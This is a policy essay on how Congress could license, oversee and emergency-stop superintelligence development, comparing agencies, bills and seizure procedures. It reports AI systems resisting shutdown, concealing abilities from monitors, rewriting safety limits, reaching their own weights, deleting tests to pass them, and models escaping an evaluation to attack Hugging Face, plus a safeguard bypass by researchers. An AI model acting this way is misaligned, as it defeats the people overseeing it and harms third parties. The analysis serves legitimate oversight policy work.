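Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* adds that the agency could attach arbitrary conditions to permits, that it could easily tighten its rules but not loosen them, and that it would be funded by the fees and fines it imposed. Drug companies' fees also help pay for the review of their applications, but the point about fines is a good one, because an agency that keeps its fines earns more by finding more violations. Congress can fix this by sending the fines to the Treasury. Published minimums and written reasons would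 make conditions less arbitrary, though they would not satisfy someone who objects to having to ask permission at all.

The current system is at least as arbitrary. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier AI releases in August without specifying its criteria.

### Entrenchment and delay

Large companies can afford the lawyers, auditors and delays that permits require, and a factor that rewards "resources" and "reputation" explicitly favors them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls OpenAI's early support for licensing, which critics can also cite as a sign that the leading company expected to do well under it. The act tries to reduce this advantage by helping small businesses and exempting research, open-source and fast-track applicants from fees.

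The permit is unlikely to be the main barrier to the largest runs. At $2 an hour per chip, the run in the example costs about $167 million, so a fee as high as the one for a new drug would add less than 3 percent. The objection is stronger for developers who build on other companies' models, since they may need new permits for modest changes. It is strongest for developers who publish weights, because the criteria would exclude them however much money they had. The 2025 act's $1 billion exemption protects small companies better.

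Delay costs applicants more than fees do. If all 50,000 chips stood idle for 60 days, the wait would cost $144 million, nearly as much as the run itself. A sensible company would use them to serve customers while it waited, so the real loss would be smaller. But the act allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to decide within 60 days, which Mowshowitz thinks should be taken more seriously.

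The statute has to say what happens if the agency misses its deadline for deciding on an application. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan, in which the government's evaluator could not block deployment, with Anthropic's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Even a power to block is weak if a missed deadline counts as approval. Under the 1938 drug law, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the government acted. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in 1960, the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, delayed approval by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, until evidence arrived from abroad that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required the Food and Drug Administration to approve a new drug affirmatively before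 it could go on sale.

A superintelligence statute should follow the 1962 rule, so that a run cannot start just because an understaffed agency missed its deadline. If the agency did miss a deadline, the applicant could get its fee back and ask a court to order a decision by a fixed date. These remedies would press the agency to decide without dictating the decision.

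## Which agency would run the system

S. 5616 would have had the Commerce Department review frontier models. Two other Senate proposals would assign their testing to the Energy Department. The 2024 model act would create a standalone agency, and S. 5493 would create a cabinet department.

The Trump administration has instead backed relying on the existing rules for each sector. According to Forkast, all the G20 members endorsed a set of "Carolina Principles" in September 2026 that favor this approach and advise against creating new regulators just for AI. This works for medical devices that contain AI, because the Food and Drug Administration already approves medical devices. But Congress would still have to give some agency the power to license training runs.

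### Commerce

Two parts of the Commerce Department already do related work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of sensitive goods, including advanced chips, and investigates violations with its own agents. In 2023 it fined Seagate, an American company, $300 million for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers. Both are small, and for fiscal 2024 Congress gave BIS $191 million and the institute up to $10 million.

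S. 5616, a U.S. Senate bill, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office within 180 days. A Senate-confirmed Under Secretary with national security experience would have run it. Eight other agencies and offices, including the National Security Agency and the National Nuclear Security Administration, would each have lent it at least one employee for at least a year. The office could have forbidden a model's deployment after a 90-day review.

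This is a quick way to start, and borrowed staff would bring their security clearances. But the bill limited the office to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and expressly barred it from requiring tests for anything else. The office could not have made a developer test whether a model can automate AI research or resist shutdown. A law banning superintelligence would have to remove that limit.

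The appeal process has a subtler flaw, in that it would have favored approval. If the Under Secretary blocked a model, its developer could have asked the Secretary of Commerce to "confirm or change" the decision as the Secretary saw fit, but nobody could have appealed an approval. This appeal would have been the only political review, and it would have taken place in a department whose main job is to help American business.

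Commerce remains the default choice in the House. The draft Great American AI Act gives Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) its own subtitle, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office. The FRONTIER Act would also rely on Commerce.

### Energy

The Energy Department has the strongest technical staff of any candidate. Its 17 national laboratories employ tens of thousands of people and run some of the world's fastest supercomputers, so it could test a model without renting computers from the industry it was judging. It also holds the country's nuclear weapons secrets, which testers need to tell whether a model's answers about bomb design are right. Very few people outside the department can legally know them. Anthropic has worked with the department's National Nuclear Security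 Administration on such tests since 2024.

S. 2938 would put its testing program in the Department of Energy, and a summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office describes a similar program there.

The Department of Energy has much less experience regulating private companies. It sets efficiency standards for appliances and enforces safety rules on the contractors who run its laboratories, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates commercial reactors, a job Congress deliberately took away from the department's predecessor.

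### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, a five-member civilian body, to take over the wartime bomb program. When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, it told the commission to both encourage and license the new industry. The commission also continued to make weapons.

These jobs conflicted when the commission, which was responsible for getting reactors built, also had to judge whether its standards for emergency core cooling were good enough. Emergency core cooling floods a reactor with water if its normal coolant escapes. By the early 1970s utilities were ordering reactors far larger than any the commission had tested under accident conditions. The commission held long hearings on the standards in 1972 and 1973, and engineers from its own laboratories testified that they had doubts about them.

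Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and a separate agency took over research, promotion and weapons. That agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

The Department of Energy descends from the part of the Atomic Energy Commission that Congress no longer trusted with licensing, and it now promotes AI much as the commission promoted reactors. Under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, the department is building an AI platform for science and working with leading developers. It has also offered federal land for AI data centers. If it licensed those developers too, it would be regulating its own partners.

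Commerce has the same problem. A July 2025 executive order put it in charge of promoting exports of American AI, and a month later the federal government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel through the department. When Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it also gave the center the job of guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. An official who refused a license to a leading AI company would hurt exports that the department is supposed to increase.

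Splitting an agency does not immediately change its habits. After the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had inherited much of its staff from the Atomic Energy Commission. One argument against a regulator concerned only with safety is that it may refuse too many licenses, because it gets blamed for accidents but gets little credit for useful products. Congress accepted part of this argument in 2024, when it told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

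Commerce's responsibility for the industry's growth could keep it from being overcautious. That might be a reason to leave the work with Commerce for ordinary AI products, but it is a weaker reason for models close to a forbidden threshold, where a wrong approval could be impossible to reverse. Requiring an agency to meet deadlines and give written reasons for its decisions can restrain overcaution without also making the agency responsible for the industry's growth.

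### A new agency or a new department

The 2024 model act would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, under a single head. Sanders and Casar would give their Department of Artificial Intelligence a wider role that includes diplomacy as well as enforcing the ban. AIP's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) tracks a separate House bill that would also create a department. That bill was introduced in June and had no cosponsors.

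Some critics of the ban also support a new agency. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent, unilateral ban but says the country certainly needs an AI agency, as he told the Senate in 2023.

Reason magazine mocks the idea that saving humanity "naturally" requires a new cabinet department, and it has a point about size. The Education Department, the smallest in the cabinet, had about 4,100 employees at the start of 2025. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees more than 90 reactors and thousands of users of nuclear material, had roughly 2,800. If only five to ten companies are at the frontier of AI, as Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated, their regulator would not need to be as big as either agency.

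By a rough calculation, the agency might need several hundred staff. Suppose ten companies each seek approval for five AI models a year, and each one needs all four permits in the model act. The agency would receive 200 applications a year. With three judges on each, that makes 600 assignments. A judge who takes one 60-day case at a time can finish about six a year, so the agency would need 100 judges, or about 33 if each took three cases at once. The rest of the staff would be testers, inspectors and lawyers.

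A cabinet secretary would have more influence in disputes with the Pentagon or the Treasury. The head of a small agency outside the cabinet might struggle to get intelligence about a secret training run. But Congress can require other agencies to share information and lend staff, as S. 5616 would have done, without creating a department.

New agencies also take time to set up. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until 2013. The NRC opened only 100 days after President Ford signed the 1974 act, because it took over a working licensing staff. An AI statute could shorten the delay in a similar way by moving CAISI's testers and some BIS investigators into the new agency on its first day, and by paying the Energy Department's laboratories to run classified tests.

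Stan reports that the pause in S. 5493 would begin at once and end only when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. If the department started slowly, companies would still be barred from going ahead with advanced models, but the pause would have no inspectors for a year or more, so the bill needs an interim enforcer. The bill also needs to specify how many employees count as "fully staffed", because otherwise a secretary could prolong the pause by leaving a few positions unfilled or end it by declaring a minimal staff sufficient.

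### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

For most of a century, Congress protected some regulators from presidents by creating commissions whose members served fixed terms and could be fired only for a reason such as neglect of duty. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but it left in place the precedent allowing it for commissions.

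President Trump then fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without citing any of the reasons the statute allows. A district court ordered the government to reinstate her under *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld the same restrictions, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled that precedent six to three. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may not give the heads of agencies that exercise executive power this protection from being fired, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*.

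An agency that licenses companies, inspects their laboratories and orders them to delete models almost certainly exercises executive power. The president could therefore fire its head or all its commissioners at will. Under ControlAI's plan, that would include commissioners from both parties.

The Federal Reserve, the central bank, seems to be an exception. On the same day, the Court refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor* (2026) takes this as a sign that the Fed has a distinct constitutional status. But the ruling was narrow. According to National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the Court ruled for Cook because the administration had not let her argue her case.

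Giving the agency long terms and separate funding like the Fed's probably would not be enough to make it independent of the president. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts cited the Fed and the federal courts as examples of offices that do not necessarily carry executive power. The exception seems to depend on what an office does, and stopping a company from training a model is ordinary law enforcement, which is an executive function. Congress also could not have federal judges issue the permits, because the Constitution limits them to deciding legal disputes.

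Trump sees superintelligence as a race that the US must win, and Cappelletti reports that he has resisted calls for more oversight, even from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A president with that view could replace officials who refused permits. Another president might use the same power to punish a company whose owner had backed an opponent.

A commission still offers some protection. Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, a president can fill many vacant posts with an acting official, usually for up to 210 days, although lawyers dispute whether this applies after a firing. The act does not allow acting members on commissions that govern independent agencies, so a president who fired three of five AI commissioners would need the Senate to confirm their replacements. If a department ran the system instead, the president might be able to fire its secretary and install a friendly acting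 one the next day. Commissioners from the other party can also publish dissents, unless the president has fired them.

The statute must specify what happens if too few commissioners remain to vote. The safest rule is that the commission can issue no new permits, but staff can still inspect and enforce the conditions of existing permits. Firing commissioners would then delay approvals instead of speeding them up.

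Commissions are slow in a crisis. After Three Mile Island, the presidential commission recommended replacing the NRC's five members with a single administrator. President Carter kept the NRC's five-member structure but gave its chairman sole charge of emergencies. An AI commission could divide its work the same way, with the members voting on rules and permits and the chair handling incidents.

Congress could also require the president to give it written reasons 30 days before firing a commissioner, as federal law does for inspectors general, though a president might challenge even that after *Slaughter*. Writing the ban into the statute would be a firmer protection, because a new head appointed by the president, however friendly to the industry, would still have no power to license superintelligence. That head could still enforce the law laxly or find that a dangerous model fell just short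 of the threshold, so the threshold needs to be as measurable as possible.

| Test | Commerce | Energy | New commission | New cabinet department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Small testing center | Strongest, with 17 laboratories | Few unless staff transfer | Few unless staff transfer |
| Classified information | Some, through export controls | Extensive, including weapons design | Needs clearances and secure offices | Needs clearances and secure offices |
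| Enforcement experience | Export licenses, investigations and fines | Little over private companies | Can inherit some from BIS | Can inherit some from BIS |
| Conflict of mission | Promotes AI exports | Develops AI with the companies | Smallest, if safety is its only job | Small, unless it gains other AI duties |
| Speed | Months | Months | A year or more, or months with transferred staff | A year or more, or months with transferred staff |
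| Presidential control | Direct | Direct | Can fire members but not appoint acting ones | Direct |

A small commission with transferred staff is the best option for issuing permits and enforcing the law, as long as the Department of Energy's laboratories do the classified testing. If Congress wants only testing, the department could start sooner than a commission, and the conflict with its other work would do less harm because it would not decide who could proceed.

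### Pay, hiring and conflicts of interest

In 2025 federal law capped most civil service salaries at $195,200. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that or more. S. 5616 would therefore have let its office appoint, pay and remove up to 50 people without regard to the civil service rules in title 5 of the U.S. Code.

The word "remove" in the bill matters because title 5 protects many career employees from being fired without cause, as well as setting rules for pay and hiring. Under the bill as written, an Under Secretary could have dismissed a tester for reporting that a favored company's model was dangerous. A better clause would waive the rules on hiring and pay but keep the protection from dismissal. *Slaughter* concerned the heads of agencies, so Congress can probably still protect technical staff from dismissal, and perhaps officials such as the model act's AI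 judges.

The people best able to test frontier models often own shares in the companies that make them. Section 208 of title 18 makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in matters that affect their finances. A former OpenAI researcher with OpenAI shares could not work on OpenAI's permit applications, and probably not on its rivals' either, since refusing a rival's permit could make the shares more valuable. In an industry of five to ten companies, that might leave the researcher with no applications to review.

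The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bars many of its employees from owning shares in the companies it regulates. Officials with this kind of conflict usually sell their shares, and the tax code lets them postpone capital gains tax if the government requires the sale. But shares in a private company may have no ready buyer. The statute could require license holders to buy back the shares of anyone who joins the agency, at a price set by an independent valuer.

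Officials who hope to join a company later are harder to police. The Hawley–Blumenthal framework called for strict conflict-of-interest rules but didn't specify a waiting period. A two-year ban on working for a license holder after leaving the agency would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also deter young researchers, whose skills go out of date quickly. The agency could make the ban easier to accept by paying former staff part of their salary while it lasts. If 20 people left each year on salaries of $400,000, paying each of them half their salary for one year would cost $4 million, which is little compared with the harm from one bad approval.

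### Fees or appropriations

S. 5616 authorized $50 million for its office without specifying a period. Fifty researchers at $500,000 each would use half of that in a year. Computing for tests would be relatively cheap. The 28 hours of retraining in the draft test for automated research would cost about $560,000. So a tight budget would probably limit the agency's ability to hire good people before it limited its computing.

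The companies could afford to pay for their own supervision. An agency with a $500 million budget and eight license holders would need an average of $62.5 million from each. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose 2025 budget was a little under $1 billion, recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, although Congress still has to approve the spending each year.

An agency's fees can influence its decisions. If it earned a fee for every permit, it would lose money whenever strict rules discouraged applications. An annual charge based on each company's training compute would avoid this, since the amount would not depend on how many permits the agency granted. Fees alone could not support S. 5493's department at the start, because there would be no permits to sell during the pause. Congress would have to fund the first few years, preferably with money that does not expire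 each September.

That would also protect the agency from government shutdowns. During the 43-day shutdown in the fall of 2025, the Food and Drug Administration could keep reviewing drugs with fees it had already collected, but could not accept new applications that required a fee. An AI agency could at least refuse to let new runs start, but it would need money to keep inspectors at the runs already underway. Permanent funding outside the annual budget would be safer still. The Supreme Court upheld such an arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2024. However, Congress would lose its simplest means of controlling the agency, while the president would keep control of it.

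### Advisory boards

S. 5493 would give its department an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of independent experts. Such a board's influence depends largely on who can read its advice.

In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers reported that there was not enough information to be sure the Fermi reactor, an experimental plant proposed near Detroit, could run at that site without endangering the public. The commission approved construction anyway and at first kept the report from the public. The following year Congress made the advisers a permanent body by law and required the commission to publish their reports on reactor applications. In 1966 part of the Fermi reactor's fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

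The AI board should have the same right. For any model near the forbidden threshold, the board should publish its advice before the agency decides, leaving out only details that would help someone steal or misuse the model. Congress should receive the full report, including the classified parts. If the agency approved a model against the board's advice, it would have to answer the board's objections in writing. No board member should own shares in a license holder.

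## Emergency orders to stop training and seize hardware

Revoking a license takes weeks, but the agency may have only hours to act when a model is about to cross the forbidden threshold. No federal statute is written for that situation. When the Commerce Department wanted two Anthropic models withdrawn in June 2026, it had to use export law.

### The June 2026 export order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while only a small group of security partners could use Mythos. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The company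 could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). On June 26, the department exempted some American organizations that used Mythos. It lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The government held no hearing on either account before the order took effect.

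The letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells one company that it needs a license for certain exports and takes effect without rulemaking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies its two legal grounds as a power to control emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. These grounds fit a company that sends weights abroad or gives them to a foreign employee, but fit remote access badly. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that using cloud software from abroad is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or source code. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23.

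Even if the department wins that case, export law could not stop American employees from training a dangerous model in an American data center, because nothing would leave the country or reach a foreigner. At most, the department could make the company take its foreign researchers off the project. The June letter worked as a shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. A company with better identity checks could have kept serving Americans.

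### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before January. The Senate had blocked a simpler bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, in September, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

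The text before the U.S. House of Representatives would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge. It would cover commercial operators that meet the cost and revenue thresholds and offer their systems to others. Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to require these operators to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely.

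The department could issue an emergency order after any of four kinds of incident:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

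The bill's examples of the last kind include a system that rewrites its own safety restrictions or gets access to its own weights without permission. But the definition has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it covers a coding assistant that cheats on a task by deleting the test it was supposed to pass. Only the requirement that an order be "proportionate" would keep the department from shutting down a major model over that.

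A proportionate order could be much milder than a shutdown. The bill tells the department to consider a graduated system in which operators could slow a model down, disable one of its abilities, or move the work that depends on it to an earlier version. For a hospital or bank that relies on the model, moving to an earlier version might be only an inconvenience, while a shutdown could cause a crisis. A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance by audit or inspection.

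The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The order would not expire, so a company whose request was refused would need a court to lift it. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

For a superintelligence statute, the bill's main defect is that the department must determine that an incident "has occurred" before it can issue an order, so it could not act on a forecast, however good. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) nonetheless describes orders against systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill also never mentions training, and a model still in training has no customers or revenue that would bring its developer under the act. If a company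 refuses to obey an order, the bill gives the department no power to seize anything.

### Whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack

Two days before Lieu introduced his bill, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which two of its most advanced models had carried out on their own, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). OpenAI said the attack happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to "pursue advanced exploitation" (break into computer systems). The models were supposed to do this only inside the test.

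Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both this attack and the June export order. But all four kinds of incident have to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside a test.

The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and that agents inside Hugging Face's systems were no longer in one. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exercise continued as long as the agents were working on their assignment. The revenue condition would be another obstacle, because a model that was unreleased or launched in 2026 cannot have earned $500 million in 2025, unless a court treats all of OpenAI's models as one technology.

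The attack would therefore probably have fallen outside the bill, so OpenAI would not have had to report it and Homeland Security could not have ordered a stop. The department could fix the revenue condition by rule, because the bill lets it update the definitions of the companies and technology covered, but it could not update the definition of an incident. The June case fits that definition no better, because Amazon's researchers had caused the model to misbehave while also looking for weaknesses.

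Some exclusion for testing is necessary. Developers run tests to provoke bad behavior, and if every success were a reportable incident with a possible shutdown to follow, they would run fewer of them. A better exclusion would end at the edge of the test environment:

> An event is not part of testing once the system gains access to a computer, network or account that the tester neither controls nor has permission to use.

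Under this wording, the exclusion would have stopped covering OpenAI's agents when they got into Hugging Face's systems, or earlier if they passed through someone else's network on the way.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to what a superintelligence statute needs. Section 8 of the version before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a company could not evade the order by distilling the suspended model into another.

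The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent to wait, the Secretary could issue the order first, with a written explanation. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the government would have to show the developer what it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order.

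A provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To continue the suspension, the Secretary has to issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding based on current facts. These limits make it hard for an official to turn an emergency into a permanent ban, but they can also let a developer restart a model because the department decided late. Suppose the developer requests a hearing on day 10, and the decision, due on day 40, comes on day 46. The provisional order has already lapsed. The Secretary can't issue a final order, because the bill requires a provisional one to be in effect at the time, and can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. For a possible superintelligence, the provisional order should stay in force until the decision, and the developer should be able to go to court to speed up the decision.

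The trigger is also too narrow for this purpose, because the bill measures catastrophic risk by the casualties or property damage that a single incident could cause. A model a week away from being able to automate AI research may not pose a risk of any particular incident. The bill also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could argue that the Secretary does not yet have authority over a training run that has reached 9 × 10²⁵.

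Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order like June's could then be unenforceable, although Commerce might avoid the rule by citing concerns about foreign military intelligence instead. A later law could authorize another kind of emergency stop only by referring expressly to section 8. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act first, a superintelligence statute without this reference might provide no emergency power.

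### The model act and the length of an emergency

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act would let officials take a company's equipment, but neither House bill would. According to Chilson, a strong critic of the act, the head of the new agency could shut down the frontier AI industry for six months without the president's agreement. With that agreement, the agency head could also seize and destroy hardware and software.

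The six-month figure is disputed, which is a reason to redraft the provision. Because the power can idle a whole industry, the law should state its maximum length in one unambiguous sentence, whatever that length is. A six-month stop would also be expensive. At $2 an hour per chip, a developer with 50,000 idle chips would lose the use of $2.4 million worth of computing a day, or about $440 million in total.

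It makes sense to require the president's agreement for a seizure but not for a halt, because a halt is easy to reverse and the official on duty may have to order one in the middle of the night. Destroying a model is irreversible, so it should require approval from both the president and a court. After *Slaughter*, the president's agreement is a weak check, because the president can replace an agency head who refuses to act.

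### Acting first and holding the hearing later

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking anyone's property without due process of law, which ordinarily means notice and a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court has long allowed exceptions in emergencies. In 1908 it let Chicago seize spoiled poultry from a cold storage company and hear the company's objections afterward, because people might have eaten the meat before a hearing could be held.

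The most useful case for a drafter is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981). Congress had told federal inspectors to stop surface coal mining immediately if it put the public in imminent danger or threatened serious environmental harm. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief, and the government had five days to answer. The order expired after 30 days unless the government held a hearing at or near the mine. A district court thought five days was too long for a business to wait, but the Supreme Court upheld the procedure because protecting the public required swift action, the definition of danger was specific enough to limit inspectors' discretion, and a hearing followed promptly.

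Federal mine safety law gives inspectors a similar power when the miners themselves are in danger. An inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the operator to withdraw everyone from the affected area, and the order takes effect without a hearing. The statute defines an imminent danger as one that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm before anyone can correct it. This definition is useful because it makes the emergency depend on how long the danger would take to correct. An AI statute could similarly allow a stop order if a model could reasonably be expected to acquire a forbidden ability before the agency could hold a hearing.

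| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Surface mining law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for an order | A listed incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent danger to the public or serious environmental harm |
| Can an order rest on a forecast of harm? | No | Yes | Yes |
| First chance to object after the order | Petition within 48 hours; answer within 5 days | Request within 10 days; hearing and decision within 30 more | Request for relief; answer within 5 days |
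| Expiry | None | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | 30 days unless the government holds a hearing |

A mine inspector can see an unstable slope, but the danger from a partly trained model is a prediction that experts may dispute. A court that accepted a stop order for a cracked dam might reject one based on an official's general unease about a model. The statute should therefore list facts that an inspector can establish quickly, such as a test score above a published limit, an agent's unauthorized access to an outside computer, a developer's refusal to admit inspectors, or training without a license. An order to stop unlicensed training would require no prediction, because the training is illegal whether or not it is dangerous.

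Seizing property before a hearing needs a stronger justification than stopping its use. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the Supreme Court let the government seize a yacht without warning because the owner could have sailed it away. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), it generally required notice and a hearing before the government seized a house, which can't be moved. Model weights are like the yacht because a developer could copy them abroad in minutes. A data center stays in place like the house, so an agency that can disconnect it and secure the weights will usually not need to take the chips before a hearing.

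### How a seizure would work

Suppose a developer is training a model on 50,000 chips, an inspector finds that the model's score has passed the legal limit, and the developer refuses to stop. The agency first serves a written order that identifies the model and the site, gives the facts behind the order, and specifies what the developer must halt and by when. The order should also bind the owner of the data center, since many developers rent their chips.

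If the company still refuses, the agency needs authority to enter its premises. The Supreme Court has allowed warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries, including mining, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it counted only four such industries and declined to add hotels. Congress could write a right of entry into every license, but an unlicensed developer would not have agreed to it. It is safer for the agency to get a warrant, which a judge can issue by telephone, and to enter without one only if the weights might be gone before the judge answers. Federal marshals should carry out the entry, because an AI agency will not have officers trained to force entry.

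Once inside, officials should cut the outside network connection before the power. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could send out of the building in 80 seconds. A sudden power cut would stop training but would not delete the copies that developers regularly save to disk, and it could destroy records of what the model had been doing. It might also cut off service to other customers in the same building. So the usual order would be to disconnect the network, halt the job, copy the records, and then switch off the machines. If the operator obstructs this, the agency could have the electric utility disconnect the site, provided the statute authorizes it.

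OpenAI reported in November 2026 that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An order given as soon as the 80-second transfer above begins could therefore interrupt it before it is half complete. The order would do nothing about copies that have already left, and it depends on the company's cooperation, which the government lacks in a seizure.

Sealing and guarding the room makes more sense than moving the chips, because fifty thousand of them fill roughly 700 of the largest modern racks, each weighing more than a ton. The model weights are more dangerous and much easier to steal. The agency should find every copy, including backups at other sites, and keep only one, encrypted and offline, that can be opened only with two keys, one held by the agency and the other by the court. Otherwise the government would hold a collection of forbidden models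 that would attract foreign intelligence services.

After the hearing, the agency should treat chips and weights differently. The chips are ordinary equipment, and their owner should normally get them back once the agency is satisfied that the run will not resume. To keep them permanently, the government has to bring a forfeiture case. Under the *Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act* of 2000, it would generally have to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, and an innocent owner, such as a cloud company that knew nothing about its customer's violation, could recover the property. At $30,000 each, the chips are worth $1.5 billion, and a court might find that forfeiting them is an excessive penalty for filing a form late. The weights of a forbidden model should never go back to the developer, but the agency should not destroy them until the appeals are over.

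The government usually doesn't have to compensate an owner for stopping a dangerous activity, but it does for using the owner's property. The Atomic Energy Act covers both cases in 42 U.S.C. § 2236. When it is extremely important to national security or public safety, the NRC can take back nuclear material or enter and run a plant before any of the usual procedures, but it must pay just compensation for using the plant. An AI statute could copy this and also compensate owners for idle chips if a hearing finds that the agency had no adequate basis for its order. The money should come from the Treasury, because officials may hesitate in a real emergency if they fear a $100 million charge to their agency's budget.

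### Abuse and speed

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The June order is good evidence for their concern. The administration had already tried to brand Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and it reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls when they were imposed. Rozenshtein thinks the legal theory was plausible but calls the letter "standardless", and argues that Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process.

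The way the dispute ended is also troubling. According to the German broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on its future models too. He kept the right to reimpose the controls. These may be good commitments, but an official who can switch off a company's main product can get it to promise almost anything. The FRONTIER Act usefully requires each order to state the criteria for lifting it, and requires the Secretary to lift it once the developer meets them.

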